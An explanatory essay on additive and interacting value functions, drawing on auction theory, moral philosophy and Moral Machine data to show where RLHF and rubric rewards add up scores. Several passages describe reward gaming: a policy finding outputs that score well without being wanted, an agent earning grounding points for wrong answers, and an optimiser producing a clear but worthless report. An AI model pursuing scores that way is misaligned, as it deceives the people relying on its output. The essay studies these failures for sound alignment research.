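# Learning human values when the worth of outcomes depends on their combination

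## Additive values, interacting values and how reward models are trained

In economics and decision theory, a value function assigns a number to every combination of things a person might get, with higher numbers for combinations the person likes better. The simplest kind is additive, meaning the worth of a combination equals the sum of the worths of its parts. Many human values are not additive. For example, a left shoe is worth little without the right one, and a second umbrella is worth little to someone who already has one.

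The difference between additive and interacting values now matters in practice because developers train AI systems on scores that stand in for human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best known of these methods, people compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the system towards outputs with high predicted scores. How much people value an output often depends on several of its parts at once, but common training set-ups score the parts separately and add the results. Economists and computer scientists who study auctions have worked on a closely related problem for decades, because bidders want some goods only in combination.

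### Items, bundles and value functions

An item is one separable part of an outcome, and a bundle is any set of items. In an auction, the items are the goods for sale. In AI training, an item may be a criterion that a response meets, a whole response, or one step of a longer task. A value function v assigns a number v(S) to each bundle S. In *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002) assume that the empty bundle is worth 0 and that adding an item never lowers a bundle's value. They also assume that money can measure value and that bidders care only about what they win.

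Their opening examples come from an auction in which people bid on bundles. One bidder offers $40 for a steak dish together with a bottle of fine wine, but only $10 for either alone. Another offers $10 for a blue shirt, $10 for a red shirt, and still only $10 for both. The steak and the wine are complements, worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The shirts are substitutes, worth less together than that sum. Here are both cases next to an additive one:

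| Bundle | Additive | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 20 | 40 | 10 |

The columns differ only in the last row, so asking what A and B are each worth alone gives the same two answers in all three cases.

The marginal value of an item i is what it adds to a bundle S that the person already has, v(S with i) − v(S). B adds 10 in every column for someone with nothing, but 10, 30 or 0, depending on the column, for someone who already has A. A value function is additive exactly when each item's marginal value is the same whatever else the person has.

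Ranking the four bundles cannot separate the additive case from the complements case, because the order is the same in each: both items, then either one, then nothing. Telling the cases apart requires a scale for how much the person values each bundle, which money or gambles can provide. Suppose the person can choose between A for certain and a coin flip between both items and nothing. If v also reflects how the person weighs risks, someone with the additive values is indifferent (10 against an average of 10), while someone with the complementary values takes the flip (an average of 20).

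Additive functions are attractive because they need only m numbers to describe the value of every bundle of m items. A general value function needs a number for each of the 2^m − 1 non-empty bundles, which is 1,023 for ten items and more than a billion for thirty. Much of the auction literature is about descriptions between these extremes, which either use a bidding language (a fixed notation for stating values over bundles) or assume that the value function belongs to a restricted class, of which four matter most.

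- A subadditive function never values two bundles together at more than the sum of their separate values.
- An XOS function is the maximum of several additive functions. It is as if the person had several price lists and valued each bundle by whichever list gives it the highest total.
- A submodular function has diminishing returns: an item's marginal value never rises as the bundle grows.
- A gross substitutes function describes a buyer who, when some prices go up, still wants the items whose prices have not changed.

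Lehmann and colleagues put these four classes in a strict order. Every gross substitutes function is submodular, every submodular function is XOS, and every XOS function is subadditive, but none of these statements holds in reverse. Additive functions belong to all four classes. The valuation of the steak and the wine belongs to none of them, because the two are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

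A small example shows how subadditive and submodular functions differ. Suppose there are three interchangeable items, and any one is worth 2, any two together are worth 3 and all three are worth 5. This function is subadditive, since 3 is less than 2 + 2 and 5 equals 2 + 3. But to someone who already has one item, each remaining item alone adds 1 while the two together add 3, so the remaining items are complements. A function is submodular exactly when no such complements appear, whatever the person already holds. Lehmann and colleagues therefore regard submodularity as the right formal meaning of "no complements".

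An XOS function can still fail that test. Suppose any one or two of three items are worth 2, and all three are worth 3. Four price lists reproduce these values. Three of them each put 2 on a different item, and the fourth puts 1 on every item. The second item adds nothing but the third adds 1, so returns do not diminish.

The difference between submodular and gross substitutes functions shows up only when items have prices. Suppose three items are worth 2, 2 and 4 to a buyer who values no bundle at more than 4. At prices of 0, 1 and 2, the buyer's best choice is the first two items, for a surplus of 3. If the first item's price rises to 2, the best choice becomes the third item alone. The buyer has dropped the second item although its price didn't change, so this submodular valuation violates gross substitutes.

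All of these definitions assume, as RLHF does, that a single number can express what a bundle is worth to someone. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this assumption to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that everything in life could be weighed, and reports that social scientists have never agreed on whether it is true. A minority of economists think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, because people also have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's. Some behavioural economists doubt that preferences exist at all.

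### How a reward model learns from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. They now combine RLHF with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

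The classic example is InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI reused with slight changes for ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons.

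The reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, after the end of the response. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A's score is higher by 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The formula allows for disagreement, which is useful because the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

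Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). If the model gave the chosen response a 0.9 probability of being preferred, the loss is about 0.1. If that probability was 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and the next update raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

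In the last step, the language model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, writes responses to new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each response, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. The algorithm maximises the expected reward of a response, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model at the start of this step. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that optimises hard enough will find responses that score well without being what people want.

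### Where training adds scores up

The Bradley-Terry formula does not require additive values, since r can be any function of the response. The addition happens outside the formula, across criteria, across responses and over time.

Rubric criteria are the most visible case of additive values. A rubric is a checklist that a judge, usually another language model, uses to mark a response. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) write the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) weights the criteria equally, so the reward is the fraction passed. With ten criteria, meeting one more always adds a tenth to the reward, whichever others the response meets. The reward is therefore an additive value function whose items are the criteria.

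Developers who write their own reward formulas often add up scores too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a tool-using agent, starts from a sum with one term for correctness, another for grounding the answer in evidence, and deductions for cost, redundancy and needless actions. The agent earns the grounding points even if its answer is wrong. In the account's words, such a sum "describes a good agent without requiring one". Shan and Shao's survey also lists other methods of aggregation, or turning several scores into one reward, such as multiplying the scores of successive steps or learning the combination from data. The weighted sum is the most common choice for rubrics, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), and it lets a response make up for one missed criterion with points from others.

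Addition over responses is easier to overlook because it is implicit in the word "expected". The reward model scores each sampled response alone, and the policy's objective is the average of those scores. Suppose someone wants five names for a bakery and samples the model five times. If the same good name comes up twice, both copies get the full score, although the second is worth nothing to the person. A set-level reward, which gives one score to all five names together, could account for the repetition. The InstructGPT contractors saw sets of up to nine responses side by side, but the training loss split every ranking into pairs, and the data doesn't record what any set was worth as a whole.

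Addition over time is the oldest of the three. Reinforcement learning developed around agents that act in many steps, such as game players and robots. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run, and its return is the sum of the rewards at each step, often with later rewards discounted. This approach rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected value of such a sum. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the hypothesis as a working assumption that commits anyone who accepts it to the view that any two outcomes are comparable and all goods share a common measure.

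Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, worked out what else the sum assumes. They start from the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Those axioms guarantee a number for every whole trajectory and say nothing about how its steps combine. Next they add memorylessness: when comparing possible futures from a given situation, the agent can ignore how it got there. One might expect the sum of rewards to follow, but it does not. Each step gets a reward r and also a positive multiplier m on everything after it, so that

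value of a trajectory = r(first step) + m(first step) × value of the rest

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, which they call additivity, to force every multiplier to 1 and so recover the plain sum. In practice, additivity means that one can optimise each part of a trajectory without regard to the others. Suppose an agent decorating a room chooses the curtains first and the carpet second. If its description of the situation leaves out the curtains it has hung, then under a sum of step rewards the same carpet is best whatever the curtains. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention a remedy for preferences that depend on the past, which is to include more of the past in the description. Once the description includes the curtains, the reward for the carpet step can depend on them.

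Early work on learning rewards from people used the same sum. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip they preferred. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach novel behaviours such as a backflip. Although the contractors judged each clip as a whole, the fitted model gave every moment a score, added up the scores for each clip, and applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals. A footnote mentions that the reward could instead depend on the whole sequence of observations.

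Newer work still adds up values over steps. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a clip's score from per-step predictions, and acknowledges that comparisons between clips do not determine the rewards of single steps. *SP3O* (2026) describes summed reward as the usual assumption in the field and notes that Knox and colleagues challenged it in 2022 as a description of how people judge. They proposed that people judge how good each action was compared with what the agent could have done. Their alternative still adds up a value for each action.

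When a chatbot answers a single question, the sum of rewards over time has only one term. Lambert points out that in standard RLHF, an episode is one prompt and one response, with one reward at the end. The sum has more terms when developers model a long conversation or an agent's task as many steps with a reward at each.

### What a score for a whole response can capture

A reward model that takes an entire response as input can represent interactions between the response's parts. It can give a low score to an answer whose argument and conclusion each look fine but contradict each other, or to a summary that makes the same good point twice. The model can learn these interactions only if the comparisons used to train it include such cases.

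A reward model that contains an explicit sum may still be far from additive over the parts of a response. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) express each person's reward as a weighted sum of features learned by a neural network. Each feature is a function of the full prompt and response, so one could track whether the answer is consistent from beginning to end. The reward is additive over features, but the paragraphs of a response can interact freely within each feature. A rubric can also allow interactions within a single criterion. For example, if a criterion is "Gives a dose and states the patient's weight it assumes", a response that does only one of these gets no credit.

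Adding scores therefore omits interactions between separately scored units, though each score can still reflect interactions within its unit. The developer chooses the unit, which may be a criterion, a step, a response or a whole conversation.

Items can be scored separately without error if each item's score is its marginal value given the items already counted, because these scores add up to exactly the value of the bundle. In the complements column above, A is counted first and scores 10, then B scores 30, giving the correct total of 40. The total is wrong if B is scored as though A were absent. Process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning, partly do this, because each step's score depends on the prompt and all the steps before it. But the labels used to train them, as Lambert describes them, mark whether a step is correct, and a correct step may add a great deal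 to the solution or nothing.

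## Do people's values interact, and how strongly?

Adding up separate scores does little harm if people's values are close to additive. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether values are additive, and psychologists and economists have since looked for interactions in large records of people's choices.

### Organic unities and the additive fallacy

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called wholes that break this rule organic unities. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives everyday examples: mediocre footballers who play well together can beat a team of brilliant individualists, and tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish. Kant's view of happiness is a moral example. On his view, happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and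 worse if the person is vicious, so the sign of its marginal value depends on the person's character.

Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* similarly asks whether a good life is just a string of good years. It is if well-being is additive, but anyone who prefers a life that gets steadily better to one with the same years in reverse order has to say it isn't.

Moral arguments often assume additivity without stating it. Kagan (1988) named this mistake in *The additive fallacy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* illustrates it with two cases from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. The cases differ only in that Smith kills the boy and Jones lets him die, and Jones seems just as bad. Rachels concludes that killing is in itself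 no worse than letting die.

The conclusion follows only if the difference between killing and letting die adds the same amount, d, to an act's badness in every pair of cases. The case of Smith and Jones suggests that d is zero. But suppose one driver, late for work, runs over a man lying in the road, while another, equally late, drives past a man who will die without help. Many people would judge the first driver to be much worse, which makes d greater than zero. No single d fits both pairs, but a rule with interactions can, for instance if a plan to murder already makes an act so bad that killing adds nothing further. Kagan also asked why moral factors should be added at all, when they could be multiplied or combined by some other function.

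In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling (2023) proves that no weighted sum can reproduce certain patterns of judgment. In one example, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for an afternoon run, but rain makes the heat easier to bear. Someone might therefore judge that they ought to run if it is both hot and rainy, or neither, but not if it is only one of the two. In a weighted sum, each factor could count as +1 when present and −1 when absent, with weights h for heat and r for rain, and the person would run when the sum is at least zero. Staying at home in dry heat then requires h − r < 0, and staying at home in cool rain requires r − h < 0. Adding these gives 0 < 0, which is impossible. Changing the cut-off doesn't help, because the two cases for running together require a cut-off of zero or less, while the two cases for staying at home require one above zero.

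Keeling's main argument uses two simpler patterns, one where either of two reasons is enough to justify an act and one where both are needed. With a cut-off at zero, a weighted sum can represent either pattern only if the two reasons have equal weight, so that one present and one absent cancel exactly. The model then treats either reason as enough if a sum of zero justifies the act, and requires both if it doesn't, so it cannot represent both patterns.

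Defenders of additivity can reply that such examples list the wrong parts. Keeling explains that they can treat heat and rain as derivative reasons, which matter only through something more basic such as discomfort, and require only the basic reasons to add up. In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz also starts from things people want for their own sake, such as freedom from pain, and defends the additive view while acknowledging that it seems unpopular in both ethics and economics.

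Brown takes the reply further and argues that, for almost any values of the wholes, one can find parts whose values add up to them. Suppose someone who shares Kant's view puts a virtuous, happy person at 10, a virtuous, unhappy one at 2, a vicious, unhappy one at 0 and a vicious, happy one at −6. No fixed values for virtue and happiness give these totals. But Brown's parts are "or" statements, and four of those are enough:

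| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Virtuous or happy | 2 |
| Virtuous or unhappy | 8 |
| Vicious or happy | 0 |
| Vicious or unhappy | −8 |

The first three statements are true of a virtuous, happy person, and their values add up to 10. For a vicious, happy person, the first, third and fourth are true, and the total is −6. The other two totals are also correct.

This method restores additivity but saves no work, because it needs as many parts as there are combinations, which is 1,024 for ten yes-or-no features. The parts are also odd things to value, since nobody can be "virtuous or happy" without being one of the specific combinations. Brown concludes that additivity is a substantive claim only when parts can exist on their own. Responses from a language model can exist on their own, since a user can receive one without the others. Additivity still matters for rubric criteria, even though a criterion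 cannot exist apart from a response that meets it, because the developer chooses the list of criteria before adding up the scores.

### Losing a single component

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argues that a future could lose nearly all its worth if the system shaping it lacked just one component of human values. He claims this of more than one component, but not of all of them. In his main example, a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom finds the single best experience and replays it forever. A second mind wants the feelings of discovery and love but doesn't care whether it has discovered or loved anything. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience to enjoy them with, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether such a mind is possible. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, compares the idea to dialling a phone number,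 where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't reach someone 90% similar to your friend.

The second and third minds are about complements. If ten components each contributed a tenth of a future's value, losing one would leave 90% of the value. If the value were instead the product of the ten, a zero for any one of them would make the whole value zero.

In the boredom example, copies of an experience are substitutes, so a second copy adds little, as with the repeated bakery name. A mind with additive values would instead do best by repeating whichever experience scores highest. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky argues that boredom may have evolved to make people explore, but that they now value novelty for its own sake. A mind that explored only to find better options would stop once further search wasn't worth the effort.

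These thought experiments show what strong interactions would imply for a powerful optimiser, but they can't show how strong the interactions are in people's actual judgments.

### Interactions in 15 million moral choices

The best evidence on that question comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. It collected about 40 million decisions from more than two hundred countries. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed the 15.2 million in which the car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

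Agrawal and colleagues started with an additive model. It gave a value to each of twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, and a group was worth the sum of its members' values. The model subtracted a penalty if saving the group meant swerving, and another if the group was crossing illegally. It turned the two groups' totals into a probability with the same formula that reward models use for comparisons. They compared this model with a neural network that received the same facts about each dilemma but could combine them in any way.

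On dilemmas held out from training, the additive model predicted 75.6% of decisions correctly and the network 76.8%. Because people disagree, even predicting the majority choice in every dilemma would be correct for only 80.4% of decisions. The additive model did better than the network when both had little training data.

Although the two models differ little on average, the additive model makes some large errors. In the five dilemmas where the models disagreed most, its prediction was wrong by 35 to 44 percentage points. For one of them it predicted that 64% of people would kill the human, but only 20% did. In all five, the car could either stay on course and kill a human crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. The additive model's penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing added up to more than the difference in value between the human and the animal, so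 it often favoured the animal. Most people saved the human regardless of the signal. These five were the worst disagreements among a huge number of dilemmas, so they don't show how wrong an additive model usually is.

Agrawal and colleagues then added terms for contrasts and combinations, such as humans against animals, the young against the old, and humans crossing illegally in the car's path. After four rounds the model matched the network's 76.8%. The improved model is still a weighted sum, which fits Brown's point that additivity depends on the choice of parts. But to find the right parts, the researchers needed a network trained on millions of decisions and had to study where the two models differed.

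They also ran three new experiments with about 2,000 people and registered their predictions in advance. The second experiment tested additivity directly. Some dilemmas set a child against an old person, and others added the same kind of adult to both sides. In an additive model the two adults cancel out, so the choice should not change. The researchers predicted that it would change only when the child's side was crossing illegally, because people excuse a child who breaks the rules but not an adult crossing with the child. They found a significant difference in three of the four comparisons where they predicted one, and in only one of the eight where they predicted none.

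This test matters because the Moral Machine data pool many people, and averaging over people with different additive values can produce what looks like an interaction. Averaging cannot explain the result for children, because if everyone's values were additive, the extra adults would cancel out for each person and therefore for the group.

The other two experiments also found interactions. Participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans, which suggests that the general rule of putting humans before animals did not fully apply to criminals. The effect of having no crossing signal depended on who was in the car's path. Participants treated women and athletes as though they were halfway between legal and illegal crossers, but treated men and large people almost as though they were crossing illegally.

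### Complementary licences in spectrum auctions

Bidders in spectrum auctions spend real money, unlike Moral Machine participants, whose choices are hypothetical. In these auctions, governments sell licences to use radio frequencies in particular areas. Licences for neighbouring areas can be worth far more together than apart, while each extra block of frequencies in the same area tends to add less than the one before. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work on American auctions, including a 2005 study by Bajari and Fox that found strong complementarities between areas. In 2021, Connolly and colleagues measured complementarities between the licences on sale and those that companies already held.

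Jalili Shani and colleagues studied Canada's 2023 auction, in which 20 bidders won 4,099 licences for about 2.16 billion Canadian dollars. Prices rose from round to round, and bidders stated how many blocks they wanted in each area at the current prices. The researchers modelled a bundle's value as one number for a basic combination of licences, plus diminishing amounts for additional blocks. They assumed bidders chose the bundle with the largest surplus in every round, and calculated the lowest values consistent with the bids.

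They then simulated the auction with these values. Four of the five companies they examined won exactly the same bundles as in reality, and the fifth came close. Simulated revenue was 6% too low, as expected from the lowest possible values. The same method matched four of five companies in a 2021 auction, with revenue about 10% too low.

These results show that a model with complementarities can reproduce the bidding, but they don't measure how strong the complementarities are. Jalili Shani and colleagues fitted and tested the model on the same bids and did not compare it with an additive model. They also set the separate value of each licence's minimum quantity to zero, so the value for a basic combination includes both what the licences are worth separately and any extra value from holding them together.

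### Why good predictions can lead to bad choices

There is also a strong case for simple models. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that weighted sums of a few factors predict human judgments well, and often predict outcomes better than the experts whose judgments they imitate. Even equal weights often work. This is partly because, in many problems, each factor has an effect in the same direction whatever the others are, and a sum approximates such patterns well. The Moral Machine result, where the additive model came within 1.2 percentage points of the network, is consistent with this view. People also seem to report few interactions when given the chance. Students choosing courses make little use of an option to say that two courses are worth more or less together, though this may be partly because reporting takes effort.

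Accurate prediction on average doesn't guarantee good results once a system starts to optimise the score. Suppose the value of a report is its accuracy times its clarity, each measured from 0 to 1. If reports are spread evenly over all combinations, the best additive approximation is

score = ½ × accuracy + ½ × clarity − ¼

This score explains 86% of the variation in value, although the true rule is pure multiplication. The largest errors, of 0.25, are at the corners. For example, a perfectly clear report with no accuracy scores 0.25 but is worth 0.

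Suppose a writer has just enough effort to raise clarity from 0 to 1, and raising accuracy by the same amount takes 10% more effort. The writer gets the highest score, 0.25, by putting all the effort into clarity, which produces the worthless report. Splitting the effort evenly would produce a report worth about 0.23, but its score would also be about 0.23, which is below 0.25. A small difference in the effort required is therefore enough to make the highest-scoring choice one where the approximation's error is largest.

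The error does no harm if the writer can raise both qualities to 1, because the score and the true value are both highest there. It matters when a constraint, such as a limit on length or effort, forces a trade-off. If a factor can help in one setting and hurt in another, as in Kant's view of happiness, adding scores can pick the wrong option even without a trade-off.

The data used to fit a score can also hide the problem. In the earlier example of complements, A and B are worth 10 each alone and 40 together. If people have judged only bundles with both items or neither, an additive score of 20 per item fits their judgments perfectly. The mistake appears only when an optimiser offers A alone, which scores 20 but is worth 10.

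## How wrong an additive score can be

An additive score can misstake what bundles are worth, lead to a poor choice of items, or rank bundles in an order the person would reject. These errors don't always occur together. For example, a score can misstate the worth of nearly every bundle and still rank the best one first.

### How much of the variation a sum can explain

Suppose n items, like the digits of a phone number, are worth 1 to someone who has all of them and 0 otherwise, and all 2^n bundles are equally likely. The best additive fit is the weighted sum, plus a constant, with the smallest average squared error. In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, Marichal and Mathonet (2010) recount Hammer and Holzman's result that each item's weight is its marginal value, averaged over all bundles of the other items.

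In this case an item adds 1 when the person has all n − 1 others and nothing otherwise, so its weight is 1/2^(n−1). Each item is present half the time, independently of the others, and so contributes ¼ of its squared weight to the variance of the fitted sum:

variance of the fit = n × ¼ × (1/2^(n−1))² = n/4^n

The true value is 1 with probability 1/2^n, which gives it a variance of (2^n − 1)/4^n. Dividing one by the other gives

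share of variance explained = n/(2^n − 1)

The share is 67% for two items, 16% for five and 1% for ten. With two items, the fit is the same formula that approximated accuracy times clarity in the previous section. It explained more there, 86%, because most of those reports lay between the extremes.

Perfect substitutes give the same shares. If any one item is worth 1 and further items add nothing, an item adds 1 only when all the others are absent. That is as likely as all the others being present, so the weights and both variances are unchanged.

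An additive score explains none of the variation in value when a person wants exactly one of two items. For example, two drugs might each cure a headache but cancel each other out. The first drug adds 1 for someone who has taken nothing and −1 for someone who has taken the second, so its average marginal value is zero. The same is true of the second drug, so the best additive fit gives every bundle ½, whether or not it cures the headache.

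Adding a term for each pair of items doesn't always help. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of a majority vote, in which any two of three items are enough to give a bundle its full value. Any two items are complements if the third is absent and substitutes if it is present, so their interaction averages to zero when all bundles are equally likely. A weighted sum explains 75% of the variance, and adding pair terms doesn't increase that share.

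All these figures assume equally likely bundles. Marichal and Mathonet also cover items that appear with other probabilities. If a person needs all ten items and each is present 90% of the time, the best additive fit explains 59% of the variance, compared with 1% when all bundles are equally likely. But its weights suit only nearly complete bundles, and it gives the empty bundle a value of about −3.1 when the true value is 0.

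A poor fit can still lead to the right choice. With ten items and equally likely bundles, the best fit gives the complete bundle a score of only 0.01. Every weight is positive, so this is still the highest score of any bundle, and an optimiser that can supply all ten items will do so.

The danger is greater when the optimiser cannot choose the complete bundle. In *Approximate Modularity Revisited*, Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2016) consider a case where the complete bundle of n items is worth 1 and any smaller bundle is worth 0. They show that the smallest possible worst-case error for a weighted sum plus a constant is ½ − 1/(2n), or 0.45 for ten items. A score with this error gives 0.55 to the complete bundle and 0.45 to any bundle of nine, even though the nine items are worth nothing.

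### Choosing the items with the best separate scores

A system often has to pick a fixed number of items, k, and the simplest method is to take the k items with the highest individual scores. For example, a traveller has room for two items. On its own, one guidebook is worth 10, a second guidebook to the same city is worth 9.5, and a phrasebook is worth 6. The individual scores favour the two guidebooks, but together these are worth only 10, because the second repeats the first. The better guidebook and the phrasebook are together worth 16.

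The loss from choosing the k highest-scoring items can grow with k. Suppose k is 10, ten guidebooks to one city score 10 each, and ten unrelated useful things score 9.9 each. The method chooses all ten guidebooks, which together are worth only 10 because the extra guidebooks add nothing. One guidebook and nine of the other things would be worth 99.1, so the method gets about 1/k of the possible value.

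If the value function is subadditive, the bundle chosen by the additive score is worth at least 1/k as much as the best bundle of k items. The best bundle is worth at most the sum of its items' separate values, which is at most k times the highest separate value on offer. The chosen bundle contains the item with that highest value, so it is worth at least that much.

Complements remove this floor. Suppose the traveller can choose two of four items: a guidebook worth 10, a phrasebook worth 6, and a camera body and a lens that are worth nothing apart and 100 together. Choosing by separate scores gives the two books, worth 16 in total. If the camera body and lens were worth 1,000 together, the separate scores and the choice would stay the same. The method can therefore get an arbitrarily small fraction of the best value.

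A simple improvement for substitutes is the greedy algorithm, which rescores the remaining items after every pick. Once the traveller has packed the first guidebook, the second one's marginal value drops from 9.5 to 0, so the algorithm picks the phrasebook, which adds 6. If the value function is submodular and extra items never lower a bundle's value, greedy picking always gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

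The proof uses the gap in value between the current bundle and the best bundle of k items. At any point, adding all k items of the best bundle to the current one would close this gap. Because returns diminish, the items' separate marginal values add up to at least the gap, so at least one item would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy pick does at least as well. After k picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best value, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

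*A New Approximation Guarantee for Monotone Submodular Function Maximization via Discrete Convexity* (2017) describes the 63% guarantee as tight. Finding the best bundle exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. In practice, greedy picking usually does much better than its guarantee, and the paper describes the reason as a major open question.

Greedy selection still leaves out the camera. After the guidebook is chosen, the camera body and the lens each still add nothing on their own, so the algorithm takes the phrasebook. Lehmann and colleagues study auctions that divide items among several bidders. They prove that a greedy algorithm achieves at least half of the best total value if every bidder's valuation is submodular, and they extend the result to bidders whose marginal values can rise by a limited amount. But with arbitrary complements, guaranteeing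 any fixed fraction of the best total is NP-hard.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Some interactions disappear when values are put on another scale. If a report's value is its accuracy times its clarity, and both are above zero, then

log(value) = log(accuracy) + log(clarity)

The logarithm goes up whenever the value does, so this sum ranks all such reports correctly. Under this sum, the writer from the previous section would score highest by splitting effort evenly instead of producing the worthless report.

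The interaction between the steak and the wine is also removable, because changing their joint value from 40 to 20 makes the values additive without changing the ranking.

If a change of scale can remove the interactions between items, the k items with the highest separate values always form the best bundle of k. On the new scale, a bundle's value is the sum of its items' weights, and these weights rank single items in the same order as the original values did. The k items with the highest original values therefore have the largest total weight.

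No change of scale can remove the interaction between the guidebooks. A traveller with nothing packed prefers the second guidebook, worth 9.5, to the phrasebook, worth 6. Once the first guidebook is packed, the traveller prefers the phrasebook, because adding it brings the total to 16, while adding the second guidebook brings it to only 10. To match both preferences, an additive score would have to give the second guidebook both a higher and a lower weight than the phrasebook.

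The standard example pairs food with wine. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) describes someone who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. An additive score would have to give white wine more points than red to match the preference with fish and fewer to match the preference with meat, which is the same kind of contradiction as in Keeling's example of heat and rain.

The condition that fails in these cases is preferential independence. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, take the definition from Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decision analysis. A set of features X is preferentially independent of the remaining features Y if, for any settings x₁ and x₂ of X and any settings y₁ and y₂ of Y,

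x₁ with y₁ is at least as good as x₂ with y₁ exactly when x₁ with y₂ is at least as good as x₂ with y₂

In other words, a person can compare settings of X without knowing the other features, Y, as long as Y is the same on both sides. Any additive score satisfies this for every choice of X, because the points for Y cancel.

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu proved a converse, that under certain conditions, if every set of features is preferentially independent of the others, some additive score reproduces the person's ranking exactly. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) sets out these conditions. At least three features must matter, and the features must vary continuously, as quantities of goods do. The person must be able to rank all options consistently, and small changes in an option must never cause jumps in the ranking.

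Two features need an extra condition, because independence is then too easy to satisfy. Suppose bread and cheese are worth the amount of bread, plus the amount of cheese, plus the smaller of the two amounts, since they go well together. More of either is always better, so each is preferentially independent of the other. But consider these values:

| Bread | Cheese | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 |
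| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ½ | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| ½ | 2 | 3 |

The first two rows are equally good, and so are the next two. If an additive score reproduced the ranking, we could add these two equalities and cancel the points for 2 units of bread and for 1 unit of cheese, which appear on both sides. The last two rows would then be equally good too, but they are worth 4 and 3. The Thomsen condition requires that such cancellations always work, and with two features Debreu's result requires this condition in addition to independence.

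Yes-or-no criteria don't vary continuously, so Debreu's theorem doesn't cover them. Scott and Tversky found the exact conditions for an additive score to exist in such finite cases in 1964, but Wakker points out that these conditions form an infinite sequence, which leaves no straightforward way to test them. Preferential independence is still a useful check. If it fails, no additive score can reproduce the ranking, though passing doesn't prove that one exists.

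Redefining the items can remove interactions that a change of scale cannot. If the second item is "the wine suits the dish" instead of the wine's colour, its points can be added to those for the dish, but a judge has to see the dish to score the wine. In one of Boutilier and colleagues' examples, someone prefers a red shirt if their jacket and trousers are the same colour and a white shirt if they differ. The item "the shirt suits the outfit" restores additivity, but only a judge who sees all three garments can score it.

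A score can also reproduce someone's ranking without reproducing how much they value each bundle. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) finds that some published applications justify an additive value function by citing preferential independence, without the further assumptions they need about strength of preference. This matters in RLHF because changing the value from 40 to 20 for the steak and the wine would change both the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts and the average reward that the policy maximises.

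### When separate values are nearly right

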